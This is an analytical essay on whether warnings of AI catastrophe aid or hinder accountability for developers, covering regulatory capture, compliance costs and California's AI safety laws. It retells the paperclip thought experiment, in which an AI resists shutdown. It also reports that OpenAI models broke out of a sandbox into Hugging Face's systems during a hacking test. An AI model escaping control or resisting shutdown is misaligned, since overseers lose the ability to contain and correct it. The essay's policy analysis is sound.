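# Do Warnings of AI Catastrophe Help or Hinder Holding Developers Accountable?

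## What the warnings say and what accountability means

Since 2023, many of the people who build artificial intelligence, along with academics and campaign groups, have warned that it could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity. Meanwhile, courts, regulators and journalists have been trying to hold AI companies accountable for more familiar wrongs, such as fraud, discrimination and copying books without permission. People disagree about whether the warnings make this easier or harder. Some critics argue that talk of extinction protects the largest developers, because it encourages rules that only rich companies can meet or draws attention away from damage already done. Others credit the warnings with the strictest duties developers now face, and some think the warnings change very little. Writers on all sides use "risk" and "accountability" loosely, so both terms need defining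 before the argument can be weighed.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm from one cause. Suppose a small group follows an AI model's advice to make and release a pathogen, and thousands of people die. (Several US state laws set the bar much lower, at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.)

*Existential risk* is the extreme end of catastrophic risk, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) retells the standard illustration, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers give a machine far more capable than any person the goal of making paper clips, and it takes resources from everything else to make them. When people try to turn it off, it successfully resists, because it could not make paper clips while off. The machine needs no malice to do this. The goal its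 engineers wrote down differed from the one they had in mind, and researchers call the difficulty of closing that gap the alignment problem.

*Present harms* are harms that have already been documented, such as when a scammer clones someone's voice from a short video, phones that person's parents and asks for bail money.

The distinction between recorded and predicted harm has become slightly less clear. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the break-in also revealed that OpenAI had for months been training models that shared what amounted to a message board. Nobody died, so this was not a catastrophe, but the warnings are about AI systems slipping out of their developer's control, and in this case that happened.

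### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

Worry about machines outsmarting people is much older than ChatGPT, but in 2023 more people, and more prominent ones, voiced it. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000, but no leading laboratory paused.

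The letter's list of policy proposals matters more for accountability than the pause most people remember it for. The signatories wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. They mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and wrote that nobody should leave decisions about these risks to "unelected tech leaders".

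On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released the second text, a single sentence titled *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center kept the statement short to help experts who found such worries hard to voice. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), none of whom had signed the pause letter.

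It is easy to see why a reader might be suspicious of the one-sentence extinction statement. The pause letter made demands, but the statement made none. It had no addressee or deadline, and a company could sign it without changing anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) did say that the world must address the harm people already feel, and it named misuse and misinformation, but it did not say who should be held accountable for that harm. It also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, so the industry was not united behind the statement.

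Official interest then cooled. By July 2025, Brookings was reporting that policymakers tended to dismiss existential risk as overblown, and was recommending that they spend most of their time on more urgent problems. Part of the reasoning was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, a claim that has held up poorly. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that models had gone in four years from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

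Campaigners had meanwhile raised their demands. The Future of Life Institute's September 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on building AI that far exceeds human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It has drawn about 134,000 signatures. Developers were also issuing warnings, though they did not always sympathise with the campaigners. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) described the dangers at length. He also complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that this had made a backlash inevitable. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter stating that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

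On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects what other insiders posted over the next two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to estimate the probability of extinction but called the pace terrifying. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

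That Saturday a chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined in, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Musk, who by then had founded an AI company, replied "Dario is right", and Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", and Congress showed little urgency.

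### Who is speaking

The phrase "AI experts warn" can refer to people in very different positions. Independent researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have no frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) to sell. Campaigners, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, exist to change policy and need public attention to do it. Frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, would have to obey any rules that result from the warnings, and they profit from the product they describe as dangerous.

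Real cases are messier. Campaigners wrote the extinction sentence, and researchers and developers signed it. Musk signed the pause letter as the head of Tesla and later became an AI developer. Employees are the hardest to classify. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote of being willing to burn company shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and denied that the fear was marketing. Zeteo's writers reasonably asked whether anyone would do so once Anthropic sold shares to the public. Coxon did resign. A resignation is fairly good evidence that an employee's warning is sincere, but it is not evidence about how the company uses the warning afterwards, since the same firm can also employ calculating lobbyists.

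### What counts as accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

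Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but his definition applies fairly easily to companies. Publishing information does not meet it, because no particular body has to examine what is published. Telling the general public things does not meet it either, so a chief executive who writes a frank essay about danger is not being accountable by doing so, since no forum called for the essay and the author chose which questions to answer.

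The definition also separates accountability from control. Control includes every way of directing what someone does, in advance or afterwards. Accountability is the form of control in which actors answer for what they have already done. By this definition, the six-month pause was a demand for control, while the auditing and liability in the same letter were demands for accountability. The distinction matters more for AI than for most subjects because no court would be left to hold a developer to account after an extinction. Bovens acknowledges that people behave differently now if they expect to face questions later, and liability for smaller accidents may work that way. But for the very worst outcomes, any restraint on a developer has to come beforehand.

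Actual arrangements differ in how firmly they bind, and a scale of five steps makes them easier to compare.

| Step | What it involves | A simple example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary promise | The company announces what it will do, and nobody can enforce it | Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| 2. Duty to disclose | The law obliges the company to publish or report something | A statute makes a developer publish its safety plan |
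| 3. Outside verification | An independent body has the right to check | An inspector repeats a developer's safety tests and reports the results |
| 4. Power to order changes | An authority can block or alter what the company does | A drug regulator keeps a medicine off the market until the maker proves it safe |
| 5. Penalty or damages paid | The company actually hands over money | A court awards damages to an injured chatbot user, and the developer pays |

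In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators might well see more than any inspector with a statutory mandate. But the scale ranks promises by what binds the company, whatever their subject, so this one stays on step 1 until a law or an enforceable contract prevents Anthropic from withdrawing the access.

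This definition is stricter than Bovens's, which counts self-imposed obligations such as voluntary audits and treats bad publicity as a consequence. By his standard, an evaluator free to embarrass Anthropic publicly would provide some accountability. Bovens also requires only that sanctions be possible. The top step here requires that money has been paid, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an unused power to impose sanctions works as a deterrent or will simply never be used.

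The ranking of these steps is approximate. A court can award damages against a company that never had to disclose anything, and an order to hold back a model could cost a developer far more than a fine. A higher step means more control over the company, but it doesn't always have a bigger effect on what the company does.

### Regulatory capture

When developers ask for rules, critics most often accuse them of *regulatory capture*, which means steering rules or regulators towards the interests of the industry they govern. Amodei acknowledges the accusation in the September essay. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Stigler never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

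Stigler claimed that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it works "primarily for" the industry's benefit. Keeping new firms out is often better for a company than a cash subsidy, which new firms would enter the industry to share. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

In the early 1930s American railways were losing freight to lorries, and states were setting weight limits for them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a lorry that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with the train. Concern for road surfaces does not explain that difference. Stigler compared limits across states and found that states allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, where rail hauls were long (so lorries threatened railways less)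 and where roads were good. Those factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel lorries and about a quarter for six-wheel ones.

Stigler based his conclusion on what the rules required and whom they hurt, not on the fact that railways favoured regulation. A request for regulation is much weaker evidence, because a company might make one out of sincere fear of its product or to keep out competitors. Stigler accepted that an industry may have regulation "thrust upon it" but thought such cases exceptional, which ProMarket's fifty-year retrospective treats as an overclaim. Companies that ask for regulation also may not get the rules they want. Under the oil import quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%, since small firms also have votes and political allies.

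A rule can protect the public and favour big companies at the same time. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug approval in his reassessment of Stigler, summarised in Conversable Economist (2022). Proving a medicine safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford this more easily than small ones, but few people would call drug testing a racket for that reason. Similarly, if an AI safety law burdened small developers more than large ones, that would be a real drawback, but it would not show that anyone had captured the law.

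None of this clears the developers. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself holds even if Amodei's fear is genuine. The evidence that would support a charge of regulatory capture is which companies a rule covers, what each would pay to comply, and which clauses the accused company requested or fought in private. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller firms. A rule that spares them would do little to keep out start-ups, but it could still benefit a market leader whose closest rivals are just large enough to be covered.

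## The view that the warnings protect the largest developers

People who think the warnings serve the largest developers disagree about how much regulation AI needs. The *diversion critics*, mostly researchers and campaigners who study discrimination, surveillance and labour, want more. They believe that talk of extinction draws lawmakers away from present harms and leaves developers with weak rules. The *market critics*, mostly investors, free-market think tanks and defenders of open-source software, want less, because they believe that such talk produces heavy rules that small companies cannot afford.

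Both criticisms could apply to the same law. If a law required every developer to run expensive tests for knowledge of bioweapons but did not regulate biased hiring software, small firms and rejected job applicants would both have grounds to complain. But the main effect of the warnings cannot be both weak rules and crushing ones.

### The diversion critics

In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argued that AI companies have found a different defence in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), an article for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. On this account, AI executives point to future threats to make current ones look small and to make it seem that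 only the makers of the systems can control them.

The evidence is mostly a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. The open letters appeared in spring 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

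This fits the theory, but ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023 and could have changed what politicians worried about without anyone planning it. Kayser-Bril also treats the March 2023 pause letter as a manoeuvre by executives, since none of those who signed it paused. But the heads of the three leading laboratories, who had the most to gain from such a manoeuvre, did not sign it.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, wrote an influential paper in 2021 on the dangers of large language models. They later answered the pause letter by arguing that regulators should deal with what companies were already doing to people. Bender also says elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a survey of the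 dispute, includes that line. In the same survey, critics who consider the warnings a diversion complain that work on extinction takes money and recruits from work on existing harms. Some safety researchers reply that the two kinds of work may not compete, and experimenters have since begun to test this.

Not every diversion critic thinks fear is the industry's main tactic. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a swift attack that portrays AI regulation as pointless bureaucracy, and notes that much of the industry fought even SB 1047, a narrow Californian safety bill. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, also found that the most common arguments were about stifled innovation, red tape and the national interest. If companies mostly argue this way, diversion is at most a secondary tactic.

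### The market critics

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, in which developers publish trained models that anyone can run and change. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so limits on open release would have hurt it. If commercial interest is a reason to discount Amodei's opinion, it is probably a reason to discount LeCun's a little too.

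David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI adviser, said that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The Washington Examiner article that quotes him accuses Anthropic of making it harder for rivals to catch up by endorsing new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. In August 2026 Sacks called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He predicted that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Sacks also said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks himself thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

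A week after Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, the conservative columnist Timothy Carney, an early skeptic, gave four reasons in the Washington Examiner why OpenAI's chief executive would lobby for more regulation. In September 2026, Carney argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that industry does not need to capture these rules because "Big Business has custody, as the father of the regulations". The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) describes the more familiar kind of capture, which happens after a law is passed, when a company that cannot repeal it takes control of the officials who enforce it.

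### Bootleggers and Baptists

Market critics often borrow a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, who joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. Yandle expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew quite a lot. He also found that some companies were afraid of losing the costly rules that applied to them.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) starts from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because customers then have nowhere else to buy alcohol. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, the bootleggers profit from it, and regulators are content because a ban that applies to everyone is easy to administer. The two groups don't need to conspire or even meet. The Center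 for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* points out that a "bootlegger" in this sense doesn't have to break any law. The word covers anyone who pursues a narrow economic gain through politics.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. In its account, campaigners persuade lawmakers that AI might turn on humanity, and developers then help shape the law so that it burdens their competitors most.

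The comparison is imperfect, because a Sunday closing law does not burden the bootlegger, whose trade was already illegal, while a safety law burdens the frontier developer first. The developer benefits only if the law costs its rivals more, so the analogy cannot replace an account of who bears the costs. Yandle also expected regulators to prefer uniform rules, since they might get any exception wrong, and a law that exempts small firms departs from that pattern. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* complains that the analogy also leaves out voters. A legislator might vote for an AI safety law simply because constituents want one.

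### Who pays for compliance

Suppose a law requires every developer to test its models, write reports and hire an auditor, at a total cost of $5 million a year regardless of the developer's size. Suppose legislators then exempt firms with revenue below $500 million. The figures below are invented, but the pattern holds for any fixed cost.

| Firm | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share with the exemption |
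|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Mid-sized rival | $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 25% | 0% |

The exemption spares the start-up the whole cost, which would take a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as of the leader's and would probably force it to close or sell itself. The leader keeps some advantage over the mid-sized rival, which still pays twenty times the leader's share. If that rival makes a profit of 5% of revenue, or $50 million, complying with the law costs it a tenth of that profit, which is a nuisance but unlikely to decide who wins the market. The exemption also creates an awkward jump in costs at the threshold, since a firm whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on $5 million of costs for $2 million of extra revenue.

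Amodei's defence relies on exemptions of this sort. Kahn reports Amodei as saying that some of the rules Anthropic has favoured also exempt firms with small training budgets or less capable models. Fixed costs could still protect the leader, but only if they were large, were roughly the same for everyone, and fell on firms that could otherwise have competed. That last condition is hard to meet at the frontier. Amodei thinks AI concentrates economic power mainly because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power, and a firm that can buy enough of it to challenge Anthropic can presumably afford $5 million for auditors.

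Kahn makes a rougher comparison with restaurants. Large chains cope with food safety rules more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Opening a restaurant costs much less than training a frontier model, so the comparison shows only that safety rules and competition can coexist.

The open-source complaint holds up better against the cost figures, because the burden on open-source developers may not be financial. If a law required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model, a company that kept its model on its own servers could comply, but one that had published its model could not, however much it spent. An exemption for developers with low revenue would help only while the developer's revenue stayed low.

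The R Street Institute describes competition strong enough to give AI companies good reason to want protection. It reports that leadership at the frontier has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. These figures suggest that no company had yet obtained much protection when the institute wrote.

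### Company expertise and Metcalf's argument

Regulation can also favour large companies because governments learn about AI from them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper sceptical of new technology statutes, argues that lawmakers and regulators lack technical staff, and that even good technical staff don't know how companies use their systems in practice. Officials therefore ask the companies, which tend to recommend their own procedures as best practice. Competitors that work differently then have to change. Yandle describes an early example of this tactic, in which London's weavers secured a clause in Magna Carta that made all cloth conform to the London standard.

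California's consumer privacy law of 2018 shows how this can happen. A wealthy property developer was funding a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurriedly passed a statute to head it off. They relied partly on wording and advice from lobbyists, who had no hope of blocking the bill and were trying to shape it. In a 2019 assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Yet *Law Proofing the Future* accepts that nobody need have acted in bad faith and that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights. Legislators depended on companies in this case without any warning of catastrophe, so such warnings can at most worsen that dependence, for instance by making lawmakers hurry or by moving the discussion to unreleased models that few outsiders have seen.

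Auditing doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic has proposed independent expert bodies under government oversight, but these would need qualified staff. *The Federal AI Moat*, an article in the commentator's newsletter The Dossier, argues that most people who can evaluate a frontier model either work for the companies under audit or are academics and think tank researchers supported by those companies. This objection is decisive only if governments cannot train or hire anyone else.

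The philosopher Thomas Metcalf makes the most general version of the case in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in the journal *AI & Society*. Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, describes the injustices that captured rules would probably cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. *Law Proofing the Future* lists three features of the industry on which the argument rests. AI changes fast, so rules become outdated and officials must keep going back to the companies for help. The companies know far more than the officials do. Money and talent are concentrated in a few firms, which can organise easily, while each voter has only a small stake in the outcome, even though the public's total stake is large.

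Metcalf defines capture as the use of regulation by powerful organisations to "unjustly enrich themselves". Because the benefit has to be unjust, a safety test that merely favours large firms, like the drug trials in Peltzman's example, might not qualify. Metcalf doesn't oppose safety rules as such. Surveys find that between 62% and 79% of people want AI regulation. Metcalf advises taking as much care over how officials make the rules as over what the rules are for.

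The three features make capture likely, but they don't establish that it has happened. They also describe AI in general, so they should worry a diversion critic who wants strict new rules on discrimination just as much as someone who wants rules on extinction. Rules against catastrophe do seem more vulnerable to capture in one respect, because a captured rule looks just like one that works until a catastrophe happens. An anti-discrimination rule's failure is easier to notice, since people lose jobs or loans and can complain.

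The two groups of critics draw opposite conclusions from this. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency so that government has knowledge of its own. Sacks likens such an agency to the DMV. The R Street Institute would rather leave the task to private bodies, such as voluntary standards organisations and insurers.

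### Promises, thresholds and publicity

The market critics favor private governance, which the diversion critics consider a large part of the problem. The diversion critics fear that a company will warn of disaster and offer to regulate itself, persuading lawmakers to delay legislation. Kayser-Bril cites von der Leyen's praise for voluntary rules as an example. A company's promise to regulate itself protects it in this way only if lawmakers would otherwise have passed something stronger. The company gains little if lawmakers would have done nothing, or if they treat the promise as a first draft of a law.

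The R Street Institute thinks competition would keep private overseers honest, because one that vouched for unsafe models would lose its credibility and its customers. It cites credit-rating agencies as an example of this working, but before 2008 those agencies gave top marks to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks selling the securities were paying them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which proposes that governments set goals and let private regulators compete to meet them, admits that such regulators might help AI companies cheat. An insurer has a better reason to be strict, because its own money is at stake. That incentive works for ordinary accidents but not for extinction, which would leave no insurer to pay the claim.

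A safety law can also set its threshold for harm so high that it excludes everyday harms. A developer could then publicly endorse the law while its chatbot continues to injure individual people. Bristow and colleagues quote a critic on what was missing from talk of machines destroying the world: "We're not talking about data being stolen. We're not talking about privacy." Several US state laws set a threshold of this kind.

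But a high threshold in one statute does not repeal other laws. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that existing law already covers much of what AI systems do. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Under ordinary defamation principles, a company that learns of such a falsehood and keeps publishing it can be liable, regardless of who or what wrote it. So the high threshold protects a developer only where the older law is inadequate, or where legislators use the new law to displace it. Ramzanali and Lenhart think the older law is often inadequate. They compare the American habit of stretching statutes written for other industries to the patches that programmers leave in hastily written code, which become harder to work around every year.

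Finally, the warnings may be good advertising. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which could attract customers, recruits and investors. Bristow and colleagues include this in their list of the ways that companies benefit. The warnings might also get executives included when governments discuss AI. These benefits depend on people being impressed by the danger more often than they want AI stopped. The investor Gavin Baker evidently doubts that they are. Kahn reports his complaint that Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centres, though Amodei blames a general lack of trust in the industry. Kayser-Bril observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster, and takes this as a sign of how radical the AI companies' strategy is, but it could equally be a sign that frightening people is usually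 bad for business.

### Sincerity and profit

Defenders of the warnings often reply that the people who issue them believe them. This does little to answer most of the arguments above, which do not depend on insincerity. The R Street Institute calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and allows that some people inside the industry share their concerns. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly says that the process by which companies shape rules to suit themselves "need not be a corrupt one". The Baptists in the model are sincere by definition. AI complicates the model because an executive who fears the technology and owns shares in the company can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, and may not know which motive is behind a warning.

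Whether AI could kill everyone does not depend on whether developers such as Anthropic profit from the warnings, so critics are mistaken when they treat the profit as evidence against the danger, as they sometimes do. Some critics who call the warnings a diversion recognize this. Bristow and colleagues, for example, want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real. A safety researcher could admit that without giving up any belief about AI.

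If the danger may be real and the companies would profit from some of the remedies, it makes sense to worry about who drafts the law. Noah (2026) takes roughly this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, arguing that Trump is foolish to deny the need for regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

The companies may also have less control over the result than either group of critics assumes. Anthropic spent months lobbying for export controls on Nvidia's chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's own Fable 5 model and later applied export controls to OpenAI's frontier models as well. Amodei protested the restrictions.

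## The view that the warnings lead to stricter oversight

As a California state senator, Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which would have been the country's first AI safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, a year later. After OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Wiener told Mission Local in September, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." He won a seat in Congress that November.

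Wiener and many others think that concern about catastrophe makes developers more accountable. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group Encode and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Roughly, they argue that fear of a catastrophe gets legislators of both parties to act and lets them write rules that bind only the richest companies. Those rules, they say, make developers write down what they are doing and give legislators a law to strengthen when something goes wrong.

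### From warnings to laws

Legislators have limited time, so they are more likely to take up an issue with very high stakes. Once hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, legislators could cite them. In September 2025, committee staff in the California Assembly wrote that SB 1047 had aimed to prevent the potential catastrophic harms "that many experts have warned of". That bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, according to Fortune (2024), but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts to make recommendations, which SB 53 put into law. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. ChatGPT would probably have prompted some AI legislation anyway, but it is hard to see why a legislature would have written a law about mass casualties if nobody had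 been warning of them.

Supporters also needed a reason to act before anyone had died. An earlier California Assembly analysis takes one from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by Bengio. According to the report, early precautions may turn out to be useless, but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI suddenly improves. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't help much in choosing what to do, since it would support a bad precaution about as well as a good one.

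Opponents could also easily dismiss the warnings because the claims were so large. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction.

The evidence that concern crosses party lines is weaker. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the final vote on SB 53 as bipartisan, and the Assembly vote was 45 to 7, according to a California Legislature record. But Democrats control the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois, so none of the three laws needed Republican votes. Some of the best-known opponents of SB 1047 were Democrats, including Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who both told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing it. Khanna wanted federal rules instead, and Wiener now cites one of Khanna's bills as a model for a federal regulator. Opinion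 on AI seems to divide people within each party, which gives a bill's sponsors more potential supporters and opponents.

### Rules for a few companies

At a town hall in 2024, Wiener said that SB 1047 applied only to the "absolute largest models". He also denied that technology giants had drafted it, saying "The big tech companies have not been cheerleading for this bill", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The trade association TechNet opposed the bill, as did the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back.

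Rules prompted by concern about catastrophe can be this narrow because the abilities people fear tend to appear first in models that only a few companies can afford to train. A rule against biased hiring software, by comparison, has to cover every employer that uses it. Supporters also usually cite this narrowness in reply to market critics. In December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to toughen SB 53, and reserved its strictest duties for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture anyway, and replies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "would be actively disadvantaged".

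Big companies opposed SB 1047, which is decent evidence that they did not capture it. The evidence is weaker for SB 53 because Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED. Business and technology groups still opposed that bill.

Rules limited to the most expensive models also work only as long as those models are the most dangerous. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and detailed proposal. If millions of people could build dangerous models, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to defend against the dangerous uses. They gave examples of how quickly models can spread, including Meta's LLaMA. Meta let approved researchers download it in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that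 a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". But a rule that misses cheap models can still be worth having for the expensive ones.

### What a written record is for

Suppose a developer has to publish a safety plan, and in it promises that outsiders will test any model with advanced hacking skills before staff use it. A regulator can then ask for the test results. An employee who knows that no test took place can report a specific broken commitment, which is easier to act on than a general feeling that the company is careless. If the model later damages another business, lawyers for that business can show the plan to a court and ask why the developer ignored it. Without the plan, the regulator, the employee and the lawyers would each first have to establish what the developer should have done.

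Anderljung and colleagues wanted the law to require companies to disclose information, with audits to check it and protection for whistleblowers. They compared this with the 1934 American law that makes companies publish annual and quarterly financial reports. Voluntary promises have proved a poor substitute. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

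The record is also useful even if no one breaks a promise. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They describe it as a way out of the dilemma in Bengio's review, that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait. A disclosure law gives lawmakers a third option because it collects the evidence they need for the next law.

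### Strengthening a law after an incident

Events in 2026 have so far followed this pattern fairly closely. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Later that month OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). AB 1 followed in December. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would make incidents like that summer's reportable, place evaluators chosen by the state inside the largest developers, and let officials issue emergency orders. This would move California from a duty to disclose (step 2 on the five-step scale of accountability)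 to outside verification and a power to order changes (steps 3 and 4).

The existing law had already defined which companies counted as frontier developers and put an agency in charge of incident reports. Legislators could therefore hold a hearing on why the law had missed the break-in without first debating whether the state should regulate AI at all. Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, was ready to sponsor its successor.

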